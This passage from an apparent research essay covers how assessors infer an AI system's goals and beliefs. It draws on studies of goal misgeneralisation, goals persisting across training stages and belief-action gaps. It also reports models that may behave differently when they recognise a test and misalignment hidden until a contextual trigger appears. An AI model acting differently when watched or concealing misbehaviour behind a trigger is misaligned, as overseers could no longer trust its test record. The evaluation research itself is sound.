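The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They disagree about the other three types, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at level 1. No amount of data from the original patients could show which model the system has, so the observer can't tell which treatment it would choose.

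We can find the range of possible gaps in recovery rate between A and B by counting. Patients of types 1 and 4 make up 40% of the total, and the second drug changes nothing for them. They all recover on B, which contributes 0.4, and half of them recover on A, which contributes 0.2. The other 60% could respond in any way. In the worst case for B, they all recover on A and none recover on B, so B's rate minus A's is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for A, the reverse happens, so A's rate minus B's is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

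The observer could rule out A if the first number were above zero, or B if the second were. Neither is, so both treatments remain possible. The observer still learns something from the record, since without it each limit would be −1.

### How common the new condition has to be

Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this counting. Let z be the condition that the new situation imposes, such as blood pressure at level 1, and let c be what the system can see about the case. For each option, let p be the share of observed cases in which z held when the system took it, let q be the share in which both c and z held, and let m be the average utility in the cases where both held. The option's expected utility in the new situation then lies between two values:

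- Worst value: mq / (q + 1 − p)
- Best value: (mq + 1 − p) / (q + 1 − p)

An observer can rule out an option if and only if its best value is below the worst value of some other option. If the system sees nothing that distinguishes one case from another, q equals p, so both denominators are 1 and the formulas reduce to the counting above.

Suppose p is the same for two options, and the average utility is a for the first and b for the second. If the system sees no context, the observer can rule out the second option only when p(a − b) > 1 − p. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so a − b can't exceed 1 and p must be more than one half. In the medical example, only 40% of patients had blood pressure at level 1, so the observer could not have ruled out either treatment, however differently those patients had responded.

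Suppose the developer plans to add automated tests to every project, and 80% of the projects on record already had them. In those projects, rewriting a faulty function worked 90% of the time and patching it worked 40% of the time. By the assistant's model, rewriting must work at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time across all projects in the new situation, while patching can work at most 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52% of the time, so the observer can rule out patching. If only 60% of the projects had tests, the minimum for rewriting would be 54% and the maximum for patching would be 64%, so patching would remain possible.

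If an assessor can create the new condition, doing so is better than waiting for it to occur. For example, adding tests to randomly chosen projects would show how each option works on every kind of project, including those that would normally lack tests. Sometimes the assessor can create only part of the new situation, such as the tests but not the new hardware. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing a system in several partly altered environments gives tighter limits than observing it in one, as long as the system's model is accurate in all of them.

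### Weaker assumptions and extra knowledge

Few real systems meet the original assumptions exactly. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under weaker ones:

| What the observer assumes or knows | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| **Original assumptions** | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| **The system's model is slightly inaccurate** | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| **The system pursues a proxy for recovery** | −0.64 | −0.82 |
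| **Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, but 90% of patients will have level 1** | −0.55 | −1 |
| **Blood pressure changes in an unknown way** | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the system's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance. In the third row, the system has its own concept of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who recover. If the observer knew nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both limits would fall to −1. The fourth row applies to patients at level 1, and its limits may be wider than necessary.

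The last row matters most for an assessor. If we know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the record rules out nothing, however long it is. "The assistant will work with different users" is equally vague. An assessor can improve on it by finding out who the users are and what they will ask for.

A system might also fail to notice small differences in utility. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by requiring the gap to exceed a threshold. In the example with 80% of projects tested, rewriting beat patching by at least 0.20. That would be enough to predict the choice of an assistant that notices differences of 0.1, but not of one that notices only differences above 0.3.

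Knowledge of causes narrows the limits. In the medical example, patients with level 1 differ from the others in hidden ways that also affect recovery. Without these differences, patients already at level 1 would be a fair sample of everyone, and the observer could conclude that 100% would recover on B and 50% on A. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that the sample is fair within each of two observable groups, and show that it still gives strictly tighter limits.

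Another approach is to find out what the system's model contains. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a system that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learnt an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions. They also give a procedure for recovering the model. It offers the system a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, and the way it chooses indicates which is more likely to succeed. If P is the true probability of some result, n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ is the system's failure rate compared with the best possible performance, the recovered probability is wrong by at most:

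√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error is at most about 0.11 for a probability of 50%, goals of 51 steps and a failure rate of 10%. This could help with a language model, which can be asked to pursue a goal. But the proof assumes that the system can observe the whole state of its environment. The medical system can't, because the type of patient is hidden, which is why two models could fit the same record. The relative error can also be very large for rare events, and these may become common in a new situation.

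### Choosing badly by its own lights

Suppose the first medical model is true but the system uses the second. For patients who take the second drug, it prescribes A, and 20% recover, whereas 80% would have recovered on B. The system's goal is for patients to recover, and it is not mistaken about anything in its record, yet its choice defeats that goal. An observer who took the choice as evidence that A served the goal would be wrong.

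An assessor therefore needs evidence about the system's beliefs to predict its choice, but scoring the result requires evidence about what would really happen. If the assessor has only the system's record, the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 apply to the real effects as well, because the true model is one of those that fit the record. But the assessor can also learn about the real effects by consulting doctors or running a trial of the two drugs together, neither of which requires knowing the system's beliefs.

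To judge a whole deployment, the assessor needs both. Under the first model, moving the system to the new patients raises the recovery rate from 60% to 80% if it prescribes B and lowers it to 20% if it prescribes A. Whether the new situation serves the system's goal then depends on a belief that its behaviour has never revealed. Similarly, faster machines would serve the coding assistant's goal if it used them properly, but it might rely on a method that worked on the old machines and produce programs that fail.

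### When several goals fit the training record

Bellot and colleagues' observer knew the utilities. An assessor who has to infer them faces a further problem, because goals that led to the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour in new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developer intended. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently.

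An assessor who assumed that the agent wanted coins, because the developer rewarded coins, would say that a level with the coin in the middle had gone badly for it. But if the agent's goal was to reach the end, the level went well. "Reach the end" is also only one description that fits. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall next to the coin, and Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to show that "move right" was the better explanation. They also found that the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, had learnt to value a location as a proxy for the coin, whereas its actor, which chooses the moves, had learnt a direction. An assessor who inferred the goal from the critic would therefore disagree with one who watched the agent play.

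Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but small variations don't always help. In a maze where the agent learnt to find cheese in the top right corner, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, so a test that moves the cheese by one square could miss the difference between seeking the cheese and seeking the corner.

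A third experiment rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The language model GPT-OSS-20B made similar detours to useless keys, as described earlier.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows how to choose situations that tell such goals apart. Two agents had to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In agent A's training, the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated where the pill was. Agent B had trained on every combination of floor and pill location. In mazes where the floor indicated the pill's location as it had in A's training, both agents found the pill about 99% of the time.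 When the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, agent B still found it 99.6% of the time, but agent A found it only about half the time because it was relying on the floor type.

A thousand more mazes of the original kind would not have revealed this. The assessor has to list the features that usually occur together in the record and then vary each one separately. For the coding assistant, the list might include a program that works, a program that passes its tests, a short program and a satisfied user. However, the method only distinguishes goals that someone has thought to list, and Déletang and colleagues warn that finding the misleading feature can be much harder than discovering that there is one.

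### Goals left over from earlier training

The CoinRun agent had one stage of training, whereas developers usually train language models in several. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether goals learned in an early stage persist after a later one. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had only one stage, and others had a second stage with a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

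Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal in training, and ran each pair 100 times. The first analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage and 96 with two.

The training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but they largely did. When Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's results, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, agents also still valued features of the first goal, even those that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they valued the new feature less than they would have otherwise.

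Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises those values until their sum reaches a target, then stops. In a simplified version, every feature starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target is 4. An agent trains first on a red ring and then on a red cross:

| | Red | Ring | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
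| **After training on the red ring** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **After further training on the red cross** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **If trained only on the red cross** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to each of its features and doesn't lower the value of rings. The agent then values the red cross at 4 and the red ring at 5, so it prefers the object from its first stage to the one it trained on most recently. An observer who saw only mazes containing a red cross would see no sign of this preference.

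In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including some whose training mazes contained a second, unrewarded object. It predicted preferences better than every alternative they tried, and it could predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages after being fitted only to agents trained in one. A version that considered only the final stage did worse. What an agent had trained on mattered more than the order of its training, since a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model.

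The coding assistant could also keep goals from earlier training. If the developer retrains it for customer service, it might still value elegant code, and a record of how it handles ordinary complaints would not show this. The assessor should ask for the whole training history and test the assistant on choices where its earlier and later goals conflict.

It is uncertain how far the results extend to language models. Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. Results from mazes also conflict. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour, while in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An assessor therefore can't assume that a system will carry over the feature that seems most natural to a person.

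### What an agent believes and what it does

Predictions from goals and beliefs also assume that the system acts on them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, test this assumption with GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. The researchers trained probes on its internal activity to estimate its beliefs about where it was and whether it had the key. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to its moves to estimate how much it valued each position.

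They then divided the value lost by a move into two parts. Suppose the coding assistant thinks there is an 80% chance a fault is in one file and a 20% chance it is in another. Fixing the right file is worth 1 and changing the wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant changes the less likely file, its expected value is 0.2. Acting on its beliefs would have raised this to 0.8, so the belief–action gap is 0.6. Knowing where the fault was would have added another 0.2, which is the value of the missing information.

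Okcu and colleagues compared the move that the model made when forced to answer immediately with the move it made after reasoning. These are the averages over 3,194 decisions:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief–action gap** | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| **Value of missing information** | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| **Total loss** | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves were more consistent with its estimated beliefs, although those beliefs had become less precise. Some of this improvement may be an artefact of how the model's values were estimated, because a poor estimate can make its moves look inconsistent with its beliefs. The estimate was worse before reasoning, when it predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 45% afterwards. Guessing among the four directions would get 25% right.

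The model's answers to questions about its surroundings are more direct evidence. In three cases the researchers describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of six reports was correct.

The model's reasoning text strongly influenced its choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into that text saying that the model's second choice was the correct move, the model switched in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. A user's passing remark might similarly change what the coding assistant does in a new situation without changing its goals.

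These results come from one model in a simple grid, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. They still give an assessor reasons to test a system the way people will use it. If the system will reason before acting, a test that requires an immediate answer doesn't measure how it will act in use. The assessor should also ask the system what it believes about each test situation and repeat the test with different incidental remarks. If its choice doesn't fit its stated beliefs or changes with the remarks, the choice is weak evidence of its goal.

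### Behaviour in tests and in real use

Assessors learn most of what they know about a system from tests, but they usually want to know about real use. A system can respond only to differences it can detect, so if a test gives it exactly the inputs that a real project would, it has no basis for acting differently. But tests often contain clues that a capable system might recognise, such as invented company names or tidy sample data.

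Let z be the condition that the system takes the situation to be real. If every case on record looked like a test to the system, then z never held, and by Theorem 1 the limits on the preference gap are −1 for every pair of options. The assessor then can't use the record to rule out anything about real use, unless they can assume that the difference between tests and real use is irrelevant to the system.

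That assumption isn't safe for language models. Their preferences can depend on the setting, as shown by the earlier finding that a model's exchange rates between outcomes change with its deployment context. Brown and Young cite two studies that are more worrying. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that common remedies can hide this behaviour until a contextual trigger appears. A model could then pass tests that lack the trigger but misbehave in real use when the trigger is present.

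An assessor could instead ask the model what it would do in real use. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because it isn't clear that a system's words will match its actions. The answers are useful mainly as predictions that the assessor can check against real cases.

A better approach is to vary the signs of a test, as Déletang and colleagues varied the floor of the maze. The assessor could take real requests that the assistant has already handled, add signs of a test to a random half, and run them all again. If the assistant behaves the same way with and without the signs, its test record is more useful for predicting its behavior in real use. The assessor should also ask the assistant which cases it took to be real, since it may miss the signs or suspect a test where there are none.

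If an assistant's behaviour changes on an obvious test, the direction of the change doesn't reveal its goal. An assistant that wants to help customers might work carelessly because no customer is affected, while one that wants approval might work carefully because someone is watching. To distinguish the two goals, the assessor can separately vary whether the assistant has reason to think a real customer depends on the result and whether it has reason to think someone will grade it.

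## Applying a goal whose terms do not fit the new situation

Suppose the coding assistant has moved to customer service and now aims to keep its users satisfied. For the first year, every user is a person. Then customers start sending their own AI agents to contact the company, and soon nine in ten conversations are with agents. Each agent describes the customer's problem, follows the assistant's instructions, rates the conversation and reports back to the customer.

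Even an assessor who knows everything the assistant did that year, and everything that will happen to the agents and their owners, may be unable to say whether the change serves the goal. Moving the coin revealed that the CoinRun agent was already heading for the right-hand end of the level, but the assistant may have no settled tendency to treat either the agents or their owners as its users, so a test may have nothing to reveal.

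The verdict can depend entirely on who counts as a user. In this invented case, before the change, 1,000 people a day contact the company and 700 of them are satisfied. Afterwards, 900 of the 1,000 conversations are with agents. The agents rate 95% of these as satisfactory, but only 40% of their owners are happy. Of the 100 people who still contact the company themselves, 80 are satisfied.

| Who counts as a user | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
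|---|---|---|
| **Whoever sends the messages** | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 935 of 1,000 (93.5%) |
| **The person with the problem** | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |
| **Only people who write in themselves** | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The change serves the goal if "users" means the senders, and defeats it if "users" means the people with the problems. If only people who write in personally count, we also have to decide whether the goal concerns the share of users who are satisfied or the number. While the company had 1,000 users a day, the share and the number always rose and fell together.

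### Translating the goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to the states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, the old utilities no longer apply directly. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then learn quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

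His proposal translates the utilities in four steps:

1. Write each model as a finite list of states, with the probabilities of moving between them after each action and of what the agent observes in each.
2. Consider mappings that match each new state to one or more old states, with probabilities that add up to 1, and mappings in the other direction.
3. Choose the pair of mappings with which each model best reproduces the other's predictions.
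4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best mapping de Blanc's program found matches each end to the same end in the old model. The second square matches the old second square, the fourth matches the old third, and the middle square matches the old second and third with probability about one half each. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would expect.

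The translation works well because the right-hand end has an obvious counterpart. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the same mapping would give the new middle square a utility of about 0.5. The agent never had any preference about a middle square, and the number reflects only how closely that square resembles the old ones.

The assistant's case is harder. In its old model, satisfied users thank it and close the conversation. An agent may do the same while its owner is still locked out of an account. Suppose the best mapping matches this outcome to "satisfied user", worth 10, with probability 0.8 and to "dissatisfied user", worth 0, with probability 0.2. The outcome then scores 8, although it would score 0 if the owner counted as the user. The mapping favours treating the agent as the user because it depends only on how well the models predict each other,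 which need not have anything to do with what the goal is about.

De Blanc offers the method as a starting point, calling it ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also considers defining the goal by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes, but rejects this because inputs are only a proxy for what happens in the world. For the assistant, the inputs would include ratings, and a high rating from an agent may be weak evidence about its owner.

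### Finding the features that came apart

Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown "model splintering". Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Concept Extrapolation* that most concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of features that usually occur together. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay reliably followed. Once surgeons could transplant hearts, a police AI with the old definition would have arrested them for killing their patients. "Concept extrapolation" means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, as people did when they redefined death as "brain death".

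For the assistant, an assessor would first list what was true of users in the first year. They sent the messages, had the problem, paid the bill and were human. The list could go on indefinitely, but Armstrong explains on AXRP how new data, even unlabelled, can narrow it. A program that learns to tell a zero above a zero from a one above a one could use the top digit, the bottom digit or any curve in either. Images of a zero above a one would show that the top and bottom digits can differ. Similarly, records of the agents' conversations show that the sender is no longer the person with the problem. If the person with the problem still pays the bill, the assessor doesn't yet need to choose between having the problem and paying the bill as the feature that matters.

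The next question is which feature the goal depends on. The first year may include useful exceptions, such as secretaries who wrote in for their employers. If the assistant kept checking whether the employer's problem was solved, that would suggest its goal concerns the person with the problem. But the secretaries were people too, so the evidence doesn't show whether the assistant would treat an AI agent the same way.

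There may also be no single right way to extend a term to a new situation. Armstrong says that some concepts have one clear successor, while others have several. The old idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear, but he thinks they would have been harder to define if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive. AI agents may similarly make it harder to define who counts as a "user".

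When several extensions remain, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. This favours options that do reasonably well on every reading. If the two candidates are senders and people with problems, adding the logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the two groups' satisfaction rates. The old arrangement gets 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and the new one gets 0.935 × 0.44 = 0.41, so the old one ranks higher. Armstrong accepts that such combinations don't really work when one reading values exactly what another opposes. They also only help someone choose an action, without showing which reading is the assistant's.

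### An experiment with CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested concept extrapolation on the game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. Their algorithm, ACE, collected images from 50 new levels with the coin in random places and received no reward there. It compared these images with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another, a person chose between the candidates after looking at one typical image for each.

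The researchers then tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| **Random moves to the right** | 55.50% |
| **Standard training** | 59.13% |
| **ACE, average of both candidates** | 65.42% |
| **ACE, after a person chose the coin** | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than random moves to the right, probably because it had learnt to avoid obstacles. ACE's gains are substantial, but it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The test covers one game, and the algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked, so independent replication would be valuable.

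Developers can also reduce the ambiguity by varying the coin's position in training, as Langosco and colleagues did, but this requires knowing in advance which features to separate. ACE found those features in unlabelled images of the new levels.

The experiment supports generating candidate goals this way, but it doesn't show an assessor how to choose between them. The person who picked the coin was telling the algorithm what its developers wanted. That choice is not evidence of the goal of the standard agent, which in one level kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

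### Asking about the new case

Armstrong also suggests asking people about the new case directly. In his "one-step hypotheticals," a prompt such as a friend's question leads someone to judge an issue they had never considered, for example whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The prompt should be brief and the first in perhaps a week, so that it changes the person as little as possible. The method is meant to capture their first reaction, not the view they would hold if they were wiser or better informed.

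Armstrong intends an AI system to estimate most of these reactions, since nobody could put every possible question to a person. An assessor can come much closer to asking every question with a language model, by giving each one to a fresh copy. The question should ask for a choice, such as whether the assistant would rather solve the owner's problem or satisfy the agent's request when it can't do both. Asking "Is an agent a user?" might only test how the assistant uses the word "user".

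One objection is that such questions might create a preference instead of revealing one. Someone who had never thought about Neanderthals could answer at random and then defend that answer to stay consistent. Armstrong expects some of both. He thinks answers about unfamiliar issues will probably contradict each other more often than answers about familiar ones, but won't be completely random, and that the pattern of contradictions is informative. He considers later rationalisation irrelevant because nobody would actually ask most of the questions. Putting each question to a fresh copy of a model also avoids it, since no copy has access to another's answer. But requiring a copy to answer may still create a preference.

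The assessor can look for signs of this by rewording the question. If 100 copies answer each of four wordings and between 80 and 90 favour the owner every time, that suggests a stable tendency that already covers the new case. If 90 favour the owner under one wording and only 15 do under another, the wording is producing most of the preference. The assessor should also reword questions about ordinary customers, because if those answers change just as much, the problem is broader than the meaning of "user".

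### Preferences that may not exist yet

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives a reason to expect such gaps, at least in people. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a list of past preferences gives little guidance about new options unless we know why the person had them. In the paper's three-stage model of a decision, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then acts on a ranking that may be incomplete.

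During the assistant's first year, answering the sender's request usually also solved a person's problem, so the assistant rarely had to weigh one against the other. Once agents arrive, the two can conflict. If neither training nor experience has taught the assistant how to weigh them, it may have what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a "preferential gap", in which it neither prefers one option nor values both equally. Their human example is choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom.

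When people have no preference between options, forcing them to choose hides that fact. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a fully rational person can look less than rational when forced to choose between options they can't compare. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), when a choice is hard because someone has no preference, preference data can't reveal their values.

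The assessor can check this by improving one option slightly. If the assistant valued the two outcomes equally, solving one more owner's problem should make it favour the owners. If it remains evenly split after that improvement, and also after a similar one for the agents, a gap is more likely. The improvements must be large enough for the assistant to notice, which the assessor can confirm by asking it to choose between the original and improved versions of the same option.

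Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles, and a company could write a norm specifying whom its assistant serves. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects to this kind of solution because norms for a role can also conflict, with no common measure for comparing them. Even a clear norm would settle only what the assistant should aim for, not whether it had that aim before the company wrote the norm.

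### Returning no verdict

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams distinguishes cases in which there is something a person ought to do but they can't know what, from cases in which what they ought to do is indeterminate. The same distinction applies to goals. If the assistant's goal definitely concerns owners but the evidence for this is weak, the assessor can report a 70% probability that it does and look for more evidence. If nothing about the assistant settles whose satisfaction counts, there is no fact for that probability to describe.

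It is then accurate to return no verdict, but the assessor should do so only for the comparisons that are indeterminate. A fault that left both agents and people without help would defeat the goal on every reading in the table. A change that satisfied more owners without affecting the agents' ratings or anyone who writes in directly would be at least as good on every reading and better on one. The assessor can report both results and withhold a verdict only on the move from people to agents.

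The developer still has to decide what to do. In his research agenda on AI safety, Benjamin Plaut suggests that a system should act cautiously when it detects unfamiliar conditions, for example by asking for help. The assistant could ask the company whom it should serve, or check with an owner before closing a conversation. A clear instruction would define its task better, but the assessor should record that instruction as a new specification, not as a discovery about the old goal.

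### Avoiding ambiguous situations

In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong advises staying out of such situations where possible. When the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold, he would give the situation an automatic penalty, "initially at least". His example is a race created to want slavery. Freeing its members might serve no purpose once they exist, but that is no reason to create them. Other preferences can outweigh the penalty, as when people reflect on a social change and come to accept it.

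Armstrong admits that the rule favours the status quo and overrides people's preferences to some extent. One commenter on the essay applies a reversal test. If people already lived in a world where everyone was happier but nobody could conceive of liberty, the same rule might advise them not to move to ours. Armstrong replies that he wants to work out the values people actually have, so he gives their present values special status. Another commenter defends caution without favouring the present, because someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one they have overestimated, and so should lower their estimates where they are most uncertain.

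For the company, the advice might mean keeping a separate line for people or limiting how many conversations agents can start. But it may have little choice if customers want to send agents and competitors allow it. An assessor should also keep the penalty separate from the score. Subtracting 3 points because the meaning of "user" is unclear could be a sensible way to be cautious, but the assessor should not report the lower score as evidence that agents make the assistant's goal harder to achieve.

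## Reaching a verdict when the goals and the standard are both uncertain

Suppose the coding assistant's developer has to choose between keeping it on research code (R) and retraining it for customer service (S). An assessor has found out what each job involves, checked that the assistant isn't mistaken about either, and tested its preferences in several ways. Two hypotheses about its present preferences remain. Under hypothesis A (probability 0.7), the assistant clearly prefers research code. Under hypothesis B (probability 0.3), it slightly prefers customer service. Under both hypotheses, the retrained assistant would strongly prefer customer service.

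| | Score for R | Score for S |
|---|---|---|
| **Present preferences, hypothesis A (0.7)** | 6 | 2 |
| **Present preferences, hypothesis B (0.3)** | 4 | 5 |
| **Present preferences, expected score** | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 |
| **Retrained assistant's preferences** | 3 | 8 |

Present preferences favour research code by 5.4 to 2.9, while the retrained assistant's preferences favour customer service by 8 to 3. The own-situation rule, which compares 5.4 with 8, also favours customer service. More tests could end the disagreement only by showing that B is true, because every standard would then favour customer service. If they confirmed A, the disagreement would grow.

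Averaging A and B assumes that their scores share a unit. If we multiply B's scores by ten, the averages become 16.2 for R and 16.4 for S, which reverses the verdict. The verdict reverses only if the factor is more than nine, so moderate errors in the unit don't matter here. An assessor who can't defend even a rough common unit can still report a probability of 0.7 that the assistant prefers research code, though this assumes that the assistant has a settled preference.

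### A job that keeps some research work

The developer then thinks of a mixed job, M, in which the retrained assistant would answer customers but still spend part of its time on research code. M scores 6.5 under A, 6 under B and 8 under the retrained assistant's preferences.

M is above R in every ranking (6.5 against 6, 6 against 4, and 8 against 3), so the developer can prefer M to R without choosing a standard, finding a common scale or knowing how likely A is. M also makes some further testing unnecessary. Someone who judges by present preferences would previously have wanted to know whether A or B was true, because B would have changed the choice, but M now comes first under both.

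The comparison between M and S is less secure. M scores higher on present preferences under both hypotheses, with an expected score of 6.35 against 2.9 for S, but the retrained assistant scores both jobs at 8. M is at least as good on every ranking, so it would be the natural choice if the scores were exact. But the scores are inexact, and if the retrained assistant's true score for M were 7.5, the standards would disagree again. Even then, if both standards' scores were on a common scale, S would win only if present preferences received less than about 13% of the weight.

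These comparisons also assume that both kinds of retraining would leave the assistant with the same preferences. Retraining that includes research work might produce a system with different preferences, which would need its own row. If that system scored R at 7 and M at 6, it would prefer to return to research code, and M would no longer beat R on every ranking. The developer could check this by training a trial version before deciding.

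### Deciding when there is no such job

If the company can't offer a mixed job, the developer has to choose between R and S while unsure which standard to use. Philosophers have studied a similar problem, called moral uncertainty, in which someone must act without knowing which moral theory is right. The developer can borrow their methods by treating present preferences and the retrained assistant's preferences as two rival standards.

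One method is to weight each standard by how likely it is to be the right one, then choose the option with the highest expected score. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for theories that share a scale. Let p be the probability that present preferences are the right standard:

- Score of R = 5.4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2.4p
- Score of S = 2.9p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5.1p

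R is better if p is above two thirds. If the developer thinks both standards are legitimate and is only unsure how much each should count, p measures importance instead of probability, but the calculation is the same.

The main objection is that a standard with very high scores can determine the decision even when it has little weight. If the developer trained a version that scored S at 1,000, S would win even if the retrained assistant's preferences had a weight of only 1%. For theories that don't share a scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling the scores so that they have the same variance under each theory. With only R and S available, this makes the gap between them the same size under both standards, so R wins whenever p is above one half, even if S originally scored 1,000. But moving the threshold from two thirds to one half changes the decision for anyone with a p of 0.6,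 and adding other jobs to the list could move it again.

In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose treating the decision as a negotiation between parts of a person, each committed to a different theory. To apply this, suppose the developer runs many copies of the assistant and can retrain a share t of them. If each standard averages over the copies, the result scores 5.4 − 2.5t under present preferences and 3 + 5t under the retrained assistant's preferences. A standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the t that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree.

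If failure would leave each side with its lowest score (2.9 and 3), the gains are 2.5(1 − t) and 5t. Their product is highest when t is one half, so the developer retrains half the copies. Doubling or halving either side's scores doesn't change the answer, so the method doesn't need a common scale.

However, the answer depends heavily on the default, which is what happens if the sides don't agree. If the default is that every copy stays in research code, any retraining makes things worse by present preferences, so the bargain leaves them all there. The same reasoning leaves them all in customer service if that is the default, so in both cases whoever picks the default decides the outcome.

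A cautious developer might instead choose the option with the better worst case. The lowest score on any ranking is 3 for R and 2 for S (under A), so this rule favours R. The developer could also choose the option that minimises the most it could lose by choosing wrongly. It could lose up to 5 points by choosing R (by the retrained assistant's preferences) and up to 4 by choosing S (under A), so this second rule favours S. Both rules ignore probabilities. Even a developer who was 99% sure that A was true and that present preferences were the right standard would still choose S under the second rule.

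Weighting is the most useful of these methods when the developer can defend a common scale, because it shows how much the choice of standard matters. Without such a scale, bargaining gives a defensible division only if there is something to divide and a default that nobody chose to influence the result. With any method, the developer can limit the damage from a mistake by keeping a copy of the research assistant's original weights. It could then restore the assistant, though that wouldn't make up for work the assistant had missed.

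### Interviewing models before retirement

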